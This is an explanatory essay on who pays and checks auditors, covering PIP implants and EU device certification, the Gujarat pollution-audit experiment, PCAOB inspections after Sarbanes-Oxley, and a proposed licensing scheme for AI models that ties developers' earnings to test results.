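The history of PIP and Afssaps partly fits this pattern. In 2001 the agency found several faults, accepted PIP's corrections and decided that the factory needed no further monitoring. Every year until 2009, with so few inspectors and no alarming reports, it had better uses for their time. A legal duty to make surprise visits helps because inspectors no longer decide whether to make them. TÜV also had that choice during the PIP years, and its spokesman told Sage and colleagues that there had been no unannounced checks in Germany for 40 years.

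### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

The new Regulation also required more clinical evidence and made every certifier reapply for appointment. Europe had roughly 80 medical device certifiers in the early 2010s. Governments had appointed only 36 under the new rules by December 2022, and about 50 by 2025. Some of the fall was deliberate, because governments had concluded from PIP that the old standards for certifiers were too low.

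As a result, a backlog formed, and by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications but certifiers had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. About 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, manufacturers said certification was taking 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before. About half said they were giving the EU lower priority as the place to seek first approval for new devices.

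In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline. Manufacturers that had applied for a new certificate by May 2024 could keep selling most existing high-risk devices, including breast implants, until the end of 2027, and others until the end of 2028. The devices had to remain safe and could not change significantly. The extension kept many useful products on sale but also postponed the stricter review of any bad ones.

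### Unsafe products and unprofitable ones

A stricter standard should remove some products, such as PIP's implants and devices that fail a sound clinical review. But a manufacturer can also withdraw a safe device because it costs too much to certify. Suppose new evidence and fees cost €600,000 for each five-year certificate. A safe device that earns €100,000 a year would bring in €500,000 over that period, so its manufacturer would withdraw it. Devices for small groups of patients are affected most, as with drugs for rare diseases.

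Industry surveys can't separate these two groups reliably because they rely on manufacturers, who have an interest in blaming the rules and are unlikely to admit that a product was unsafe. Better evidence would show whether the manufacturer applied at all, whether the certifier refused on safety grounds, and whether the device is still on sale in other countries with strict regulators. If a manufacturer never applied because of the cost, its device neither passed nor failed a safety test. Some old devices have never had good clinical data, and nobody knows which group they belong in.

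Some of the clearer warnings about cost have come from children's heart specialists, who rely on a few specialised catheters that sell in tiny numbers and have no good substitute. In 2024 EU guidance made it easier to certify such "orphan" devices, defined as those for conditions affecting no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU. Manufacturers can now launch them with more limited clinical evidence if they collect more afterwards.

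In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision that would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace full renewal with periodic reviews that depend on risk. It would also allow longer gaps between surveillance audits and limit unannounced visits to cases where the certifier has reason for concern. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before the changes become law.

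Dropping the five-year renewal would directly help low-revenue devices, because their makers would no longer face the full cost repeatedly. The change to surprise visits is harder to defend, because the old rules also did not require certifiers to act unless they had evidence of a problem, and TÜV audited PIP for seven years without seeing any.

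## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV, but we can't tell from one scandal whether that arrangement made TÜV less careful. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, gives better evidence. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how about half of 473 factories got their auditors, then measured how honest the auditors were and how much the factories polluted.

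### Audits that cost less than the tests

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories and has too few staff to inspect them all properly, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to also have a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the board. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid the audit firm. This is the usual arrangement in audit markets, and some proposals for auditing AI developers also use it.

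The court knew about the conflict of interest and set some limits, but auditors still needed factories to hire them. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

The prices suggest that many auditors skipped the work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. A factory that shops around rewards auditors for being lenient and cheap, and an auditor can be both by making up the readings. The board thought the reports were unreliable and did little with them. Factory owners asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

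### What the experiment changed

The trial covered the 2009 and 2010 audits in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
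- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These back-checks measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

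The colleges were a sensible choice because they belonged to a different class of auditor and could not compete for these factories' business. But the accuracy score averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor could offset an understatement of one pollutant by overstating another.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups.

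### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within this limit, including 73% that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% of factories in that range and 59% over the limit.

The back-checks showed that the auditors must have been inventing or altering readings. The clustering alone would not have proved this, because factories might have cleaned up just enough to comply, as with refrigerators at the Energy Star mark, or the government might have set the limit at a level most of them already met. In either case, the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too, but they were spread widely.

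The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors did. An auditor who writes down a figure just under the limit without measuring saves the cost of the test, even if the true figure would have made the client look better. Some of the false readings may therefore have come from laziness as much as from a wish to please the client.

The table compares the two systems. The figures for all pollutants are approximate.

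| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checks found, so some false reporting clearly continued.

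In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a new-system factory. Better auditors volunteering for the new system therefore does not explain the result. These firms were much more honest with some clients than with others, depending on the terms, which counts against some researchers' argument that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are closely involved with a client.

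Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings. Two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### The dirtiest factories cleaned up

Pollution at new-system factories fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30. Air pollution fell by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, reports an overall fall of 28%.

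A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and this rise could also be due to chance. Factories far above the limit cut their pollution, while those slightly above it mostly did not.

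The board's penalties explain why, because in practice they set a much looser standard than the law did. When a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power or water. The rest were letters and citations. Above ten times the limit, the severe actions made up more than 70%. Suppose a severe penalty costs a factory 400 and cleaning up costs 100. If an honest report brings a 70% chance of the penalty, the factory expects to lose 280 and cleans up. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose 40 and keeps polluting.

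A factory could also avoid the audit. About 30% of the factories in the study filed no report in a given year, although the board could close them for this. Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were among those that didn't file. Honest auditors give such factories more reason not to file, but filing rates did not clearly fall under the new system.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

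### Which parts of the package mattered

Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks started together at the same factories, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The trial was too small to test each one alone, and some would probably have failed on their own. If factories had still chosen their auditors, for example, auditors known for leniency would still have won business.

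The higher fee is the change least likely to have worked by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been making up readings would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more per factory to take real ones. The new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old average, and an auditor could keep the increase without doing the work.

Even the accuracy bonus did not cover the 26,000-rupee cost of honest work, because an auditor who moved from the lowest pay band to the highest gained only 17,500 rupees per audit. On these figures, an auditor who made up the readings and accepted the lowest pay would have earned more per audit, after costs, than one who measured carefully. Auditors were probably also afraid of losing future work or their certification if the back-checks exposed them.

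The bonus still seems to have helped. It began a year after the other changes, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether reported pollution jumped at that point. Reported pollution at new-system factories rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, relative to the existing trends in the two groups. This comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

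There is also tentative evidence that back-checks can help even when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system when they had recently had a client back-checked under that system. Public inspection of accounting firms is based on the same idea.

### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

Over the same period, the team tested whether the board's own inspectors could reduce pollution by visiting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) covers 960 factories, including the 473 in the audit trial. Half of the 960 received extra inspections. According to J-PAL's short summary of the design, of the same title, each of these factories was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. This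 more than doubled the number of inspections. Inspectors could not choose which factories got the extra visits.

The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. Among factories that got no other treatment from the inspection study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, estimate that average pollution fell by 0.016 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The board also sent some factories a letter reminding them of the limits, but it had no significant effect.

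Most of the extra visits probably went to the wrong factories. When inspectors choose where to go, half of all factories get less than one visit a year, while those they expect to be dirtiest may get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the board chooses leads to three times as much clean-up as a random one. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental results.

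Many inspections also had no consequences. In the group without extra visits, the board took no action against the factory about 83% of the time when it had a chance to act. The supplement's estimates imply that this was true about 70% of the time even after a reading more than five times the limit. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which factories were receiving extra inspections, so they were not going easier on those factories.

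Honest audits had more effect than extra random visits because they corrected false information about the factories that had the most to fear from the board. Under the old system, a factory polluting at ten times the limit could submit a report that put it just below the limit. A truthful report exposed it to closure. An extra random visit usually went to a factory that was either compliant or too close to the limit to face a severe penalty. The board was already visiting many of the factories it suspected of polluting most, but its information was so poor that it must have missed some.

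The contrast between the two experiments is less certain than it looks from the averages. Allowing for sampling error, honest audits could have cut pollution by 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the extra inspections could have cut it by up to 0.19 or raised it by up to 0.15, so the ranges overlap. Also, about half the factories in the inspection trial were outside the audit scheme, and these tended to produce less wastewater, so they may have had less pollution to cut.

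The results on randomness are consistent with each other. Assigning auditors at random stops a factory from picking a lenient one. But if inspections are also random, the board can't use what it knows about where the worst polluters are. A regulator can therefore assign auditors by lottery and still send its own inspectors to the factories it suspects most.

### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012, but the audits were based on a court order, so the board also needed the High Court's permission, which it didn't get until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and factories have paid a fixed, non-negotiable fee.

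The back-checks did not continue after the change. 3ie, which helped fund the study, found in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of having experts repeat the measurements on site. No official explained why, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been to blame.

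Gujarat therefore dropped the back-checks, which gave auditors the clearest reason to fear being caught. Every auditor in the new system faced back-checks during the trial, so we can't tell from the 80% fall in false reports how well random assignment and fixed fees work without them. Auditors no longer need to please a factory to be hired again, but they can still save money by making up readings.

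The board can also reward good work by assigning an auditor more clients. ATIRA, one of the recognised auditors, says on its website that these assignments depend partly on quality and integrity. To use this well, the board needs to know which auditors are honest. Officials could look for suspicious clusters of readings just under the limit from the office, but auditors who knew this could spread out their invented readings.

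Two other states, Andhra Pradesh and Odisha, considered versions of Gujarat's scheme, but 3ie found that neither had adopted one by 2019. National rules at that time required factories only to report on their own compliance once a year.

India's government issued national rules for environmental auditors on 29 August 2025. The rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary from an exam-coaching company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

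## Company accounts in the United States: inspecting the auditors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish yearly accounts with an outside auditor's opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. Without that opinion, it can't easily raise money from the public or keep its stock-exchange listing. The company pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat paid theirs before the reform. Congress kept that arrangement after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, which until then had mostly reviewed each other.

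The auditor's fee may not depend on its opinion. Under the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, an auditor loses its independence if it takes any fee from the client that varies with a finding or result, including fees for services other than the audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the financial regulator that oversees the PCAOB. Its *Office of the Chief Accountant* gives the example of an auditor that would keep 30% of any tax its advice saved the client.

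This rule bans a bonus for a clean opinion, but the auditor still wants the client to rehire it. Suppose the auditor earns a profit of $500,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for ten years. If the client would dismiss it for an unwelcome opinion, the auditor could lose up to $5 million by being honest, even though this year's fee is the same either way. Sarbanes-Oxley reduced this pressure by having independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers, and by banning auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

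### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and generally at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Fourteen American firms were on the yearly cycle in 2024. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, inspectors choose most of the audits they review because the accounts seem more likely to contain a serious error, and pick the rest at random. The audit firm has no say in the choice. Combining the two methods lets inspectors use what they know about risky companies, which the extra inspections in Gujarat did not allow, and leaves no audit completely safe from review.

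Inspectors choose parts of an audit, read the auditor's working papers for those parts, and interview the staff who did the work. If they think something is missing, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing. The firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to report it.

PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains that inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its managers or books. They can still find that the auditor lacked the evidence for its opinion.

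A predictable inspection date matters less here than it did for PIP, because inspectors mostly look at finished audits. A firm that skipped the work in March can't do it properly in September, though it could tamper with the files. At KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, former PCAOB employees obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and staff revised some of the working papers after the firm had issued its opinions. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

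The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection. Part I.A lists the audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, and the share of inspected audits on this list is the firm's deficiency rate. The report identifies companies only by a letter, so an investor can't look up whether a particular company had a poor audit.

The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality-control system, such as how the firm monitors its own audits, private for 12 months. It publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then, as it did in September with criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems within the year, but investors may not learn of a serious weakness during that time.

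### What a bad audit costs the auditor

A deficiency in an inspection report carries no automatic fine. Inspectors can refer the case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff, who have to bring specific charges and let the firm defend itself. The U.S. Code allows fines of up to $2 million per violation for a firm and $100,000 for an individual, before adjustment for inflation. If the violation was knowing, reckless or part of a pattern of negligence, the limits rise to $15 million and $750,000. In those cases, the PCAOB can also bar individuals and suspend or revoke the firm's registration, which it needs to audit listed companies.

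Inspectors reviewed about 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in the 2025 cycle. Suppose a firm has 1,000 listed clients and could save $100,000 by skimping on one audit. If inspectors chose the 64 audits at random, each would have a 6.4% chance of review, and skimping would be profitable unless getting caught cost the firm at least about $1.6 million. If a client looked risky and its audit had a 25% chance of review, a cost of $400,000 would be enough to remove the profit. Choosing audits by risk strengthens the deterrent for risky clients but weakens it for clients that look safe.

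Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 33 cases completed in 2025 over the performance of audits, with total penalties of $17.6 million. That is an average of about $530,000 per case, and many deficiencies never lead to a case. Fines alone would be a weak deterrent for the firm in this example, so deterrence would depend largely on whether it also fears lawsuits, losing clients or losing its registration.

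The PCAOB's enforcement slowed sharply when its leadership changed in July 2025. It had completed 28 of that year's 33 cases, which accounted for 98% of the year's penalties, before its chair left.

### The fall in deficiency rates

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and reviewed parts of 780 audits. The table's rates for 2024 and 2025 come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and those for 2023 come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their clients make up about 80% of the value of US-listed companies.

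| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected yearly | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

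These figures don't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors look for risky ones. The firms in each group also change. The yearly group lost BF Borgers after 2023; the SEC shut the firm out of the market in May 2024, accusing it of a massive fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. But a change in the mix of large and small firms can't explain the 2025 fall, because it appears in every American group.

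*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives reasons to doubt that audits improved this much. EY's rate dropped from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years, and the post puts the odds of the last drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their combined rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. But the odds calculation assumes that the inspected audits were chosen at random, and most were not. A change in how inspectors chose audits could also have affected the rate.

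The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. An audit firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the PCAOB, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The previous year's Big Four reports all carried the same date, but the latest are dated from May to July, which would fit a dispute over some of the findings. The process is confidential, and the post presents this as speculation.

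Smaller American firms improved too, which special treatment for the Big Four would not explain. BDO's deficiency rate was 86% in 2023, and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that it was 34% in 2025. General leniency might explain this, but then the rate for foreign members of the global networks should probably have fallen as well, and it rose slightly. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a similar small rise, from 34% to 35%, in a survey of audit regulators around the world. The pattern is consistent with either better audits in the United States or softer treatment of American firms.

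The PCAOB's staff attributed the smaller improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, says the board is still working out what caused the 2025 results. If companies later have to correct an unusually large number of accounts from these years, that would suggest the inspectors missed something.

### A smaller regulator with the same powers

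In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB therefore kept its legal powers to set audit standards, inspect firms and punish them, although the SEC has since replaced all but one of its board members.

The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms neither choose their inspector nor pay it directly. But the SEC must approve the budget. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* sets out cuts of 9.4% in the budget, to $362.1 million, and in staff from 864 to 817. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement, and a plan to overhaul inspections.

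Logothetis wants inspectors to use each audit firm's own assessment of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might let them inspect more audits, but it would also give firms some influence for the first time over which audits are inspected, because a firm could rate a badly audited client as safe. Random selection would be the main protection against that, so it would matter more than it does now.

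The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. Its new plan puts more emphasis on inspecting those systems, so the PCAOB's own inspectors would have to do more of the checking with fewer staff.

### Do inspections improve audits?

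Inspectors produce the deficiency rate themselves, so a fall in it can't show that inspections work. Researchers have looked for other signs of audit quality, and for auditors that went uninspected for reasons unrelated to their work.

Foreign auditors provide one such comparison. American law requires foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States to accept PCAOB inspections, but some governments, including China's, refused to let the inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive the coming year and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The two groups had not differed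 in this way before the inspections began.

That last result makes it less likely that the open countries had better auditors all along. But a government that let in American inspectors may also have been tightening its own supervision of auditors at the same time, and the measured difference would then include the effects of both. More warnings are also only an indirect measure of audit quality, because a nervous auditor might issue them to healthy companies.

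In 2020, Congress required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. China gave the PCAOB access that year. The threat worked through the participation condition, because Chinese companies valued their American listings and could keep them only if their auditors were open to inspection.

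DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied what auditors do after a bad inspection report. Auditors of larger listed companies must give an opinion on the company's internal controls (the checks that catch errors and fraud in the accounts) as well as on the accounts themselves. They followed the same audit firms over time and allowed for changes that affected all the firms in a given year. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later judged more clients' controls to be unsound and charged higher fees.

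They also checked whether the extra failures were deserved. Auditors became more likely to fail companies whose accounts for the same year later proved wrong, which suggests the auditors were not just being harsher with everyone. Following each audit firm over time removes the effect of any fixed difference between good and bad auditors. But the PCAOB did not criticize firms at random. If an audit firm's clients were getting worse, inspectors might find more deficiencies and the firm might fail more clients, even if neither caused the other.

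Shroff (2020), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, found that after the PCAOB inspected foreign auditors, the auditors' clients raised more outside capital and invested more than comparable companies. A general boom is an unlikely explanation, because the PCAOB inspected different auditors at different times and the clients did not choose when. The result shows that inspections can change how much capital investors are willing to provide. It doesn't show whether the accounts improved or investors trusted the same accounts more, or whether the companies invested the extra money well.

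Unlike the Gujarat experiments, none of the three studies assigned inspections at random. But they have different weaknesses, so explaining away all three results would take a different coincidence for each. They support the view that inspections improved audits, but they all cover earlier years, so they can't settle the argument over the 2025 figures.

### The small auditors that left

More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley (DeFond and Lennox, 2011, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*). Cost alone could explain exits like these. Suppose registration and preparing for inspections cost an auditor $50,000 a year, and each listed client brings in a profit of $20,000. An auditor would then need at least three listed clients to make money, however good its work was.

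DeFond and Lennox found that the auditors that left were worse than similar ones that stayed, which cost alone would not explain. Those that left were more likely to have avoided the profession's earlier peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and those that did have a review or an inspection received more serious criticism. Their former clients were also more likely to be warned by the next auditor that they might not survive.

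This is the best evidence that a stricter regime can raise average quality by driving firms out. A weak auditor had to improve or face bad reports, so staying was harder for it than for a good one. The evidence from replacement auditors is less clear, because they may be more cautious with a client they don't know. The auditors that left were worse on average, but some good small ones probably left too, which would have reduced the choice for small companies.

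In 2025, 863 of the 1,444 firms registered with the PCAOB did no audits of listed companies or brokers, nor any substantial part of one, according to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). The number of registered firms is therefore a poor guide to how many auditors a company can choose from.

### The companies that stayed small

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess their company's internal controls and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to give its own opinion on them. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it falls most heavily on small companies. The SEC let companies delay complying if their public float (the shares held by outside investors) was worth less than $75 million.

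In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used this line to measure the cost of compliance. A company with a float of $80 million is much like one with $70 million, except that it had to comply. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended, but also sharply raised audit fees and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies.

Some companies might have stayed just under the threshold on purpose, which would make the two groups less alike. Iliev dealt with this by using companies' floats from before they had a reason to avoid the threshold. The result applies to small companies in the first years, when auditors were still learning the job and before the PCAOB simplified its standard in 2007. We can learn little from it about large companies, and it leaves out any benefit to the rest of the market from greater trust in accounts.

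Some companies held themselves back. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies below the $75 million float threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and published more bad news than comparable companies. All of these would help keep a company's float below the threshold.

This can make sense. Suppose compliance costs $500,000 a year, which lowers a company's value by about $5 million. A company with a float of $72 million could issue $10 million of new shares to fund a project that would add $3 million to its value. But the new shares would take it over the threshold and leave it $2 million worse off, so it would forgo a project that was otherwise worth doing.

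In 2010 Congress made the exemption from the auditor's opinion permanent for companies below the threshold. In 2020 the SEC extended it to many larger companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Moving a threshold to exempt more companies also gives others a reason to stop growing just below the new one.

### The companies that left

A company can also escape the rules by leaving the public market. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009), in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, compared takeovers of American companies with takeovers abroad, where the act did not apply. In the first year after the act passed, small American companies became more likely to sell themselves to private buyers, while large companies showed little change.

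Other companies "went dark", meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, found that these cases jumped and attributed the increase largely to Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of the companies were struggling and went dark to save money. At others, especially those with weak governance, insiders seemed to want less scrutiny.

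When a weak auditor leaves the market, its clients hire another one, but when a company goes dark, its shareholders still own the same business and know less about it. The average quality of the remaining companies' accounts may well have risen after these exits, but that doesn't by itself show that the market improved. Share prices fell heavily when companies announced that they were going dark, though some of the fall may have come from investors guessing that the company was in trouble.

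The overall effect on the number of listed companies seems to have been modest. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, measured how tightly companies clustered below several regulatory thresholds, including the one for section 404, and used this to estimate what they were willing to give up to stay there. They put the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of market value for the median listed company. These costs discouraged private companies from listing more than they drove listed companies out, and explained only a small part of the long decline in listings. Not all of the 4.1% is waste, because the data don't distinguish insiders who avoid a threshold to escape scrutiny from those who avoid it to save on fees.

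## Proposed licences for AI models: earnings that depend on test results

Sarbanes-Oxley drove out weak auditors and secretive companies, but probably also some sound ones that could not afford to comply. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Anurag Singh, Julian Rodemann and colleagues ask when a regulator of AI models could keep out every bad applicant without excluding any good ones. In their scheme, a developer's test results determine how much it may earn. They have tested it only in simulations and one small image experiment.

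### A fee and a menu of licences

The scheme has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a requirement, an entry fee, a cap on earnings and a menu of licences. Each licence is a formula that turns test results into the most the developer may earn.
2. The developer decides whether to enter. If it does, it pays the fee and picks a licence.
3. The regulator tests the model by looking only at its answers, without seeing its training data or inner workings.
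4. The formula gives the developer's permitted earnings, up to the cap.

The scheme aims to set licence terms so that a developer whose model breaks the requirement can expect to earn no more than the fee, whichever licence it picks. A developer whose model meets the requirement should expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence. If both conditions hold, every compliant developer enters and every non-compliant one stays out, which Singh and colleagues call the perfect market outcome. A non-compliant developer could still choose to enter, so the scheme relies on developers acting on their average earnings.

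The simplest licence allows full earnings after a pass and nothing after a fail. With a fee of 15 and an earnings cap of 250, the cost-over-revenue rule from drug approval limits the false-pass rate to 15/250, or 6%. Singh and colleagues simulate a licence that bans the use of a sensitive personal attribute and sets the fee at 15% of the revenue at stake. All developers that violate the ban enter once the false-pass rate exceeds 15%, and no developers enter at very strict settings.

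### Mixing two bad models

Suppose a chatbot must answer more than 70% of questions correctly in English and more than 70% in Spanish. A developer has two models that each fail in one language.

| Service | Correct in English | Correct in Spanish | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | No |
| Model B | 65% | 95% | No |
| Each question goes to A or B at random | 80% | 80% | Yes |

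The mixed service meets the rule even though the developer has not improved either model and the average across the two languages is 80% in every row.

No menu of licences can keep out both model A and model B and still attract the mixed service, even though the mixed service complies. Suppose the fee is $10 million and earnings under each licence depend on the answer to one randomly chosen question. To keep out A and B, the regulator must ensure that neither would earn more than $10 million on average from any licence. The mixed service behaves like A half the time and like B the other half, so its average earnings from any licence are halfway between theirs and cannot exceed $10 million either.

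Singh and colleagues prove that, in general, a scheme can achieve both aims only if every random mixture of non-compliant behaviours also counts as non-compliant. A model exactly on the pass mark must also count as failing. A set of behaviours with these properties is closed and convex, and the paper calls it a "credal set".

Conversely, if the condition holds, then for any compliant model, some way of scoring the answers gives it a higher average than every non-compliant model. The regulator can rescale that score into a licence that pays, on average, slightly more than the fee to the compliant developer and no more than the fee to non-compliant developers.

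### Why checklists usually fail the condition

A requirement based on a single average satisfies the condition, because a developer can't mix two models that are right 69% of the time into one that is right 71% of the time. A checklist usually doesn't, because a developer can mix models that each fail a different item into one that passes every item. Rules about the worst-served group or the gap between two groups have the same problem. If one model favours men by 30 percentage points and another favours women by 30, an equal mixture of the two has no gap.

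Singh and colleagues offer the regulator two options, and both have drawbacks. One is to treat every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the chatbot example, a model that scores 100% in English and 70% in Spanish narrowly fails, as does a model with those scores reversed. Mixing the two gives 85% in both languages, so the regulator would have to require an average above 85%. A single model that scored 84% in both languages would then have no reason to enter, even though it would comfortably meet the original rule.

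The regulator can instead replace the checklist with a weighted average. If the average had to exceed 70%, model A would pass, although it gets 35% of its Spanish answers wrong.

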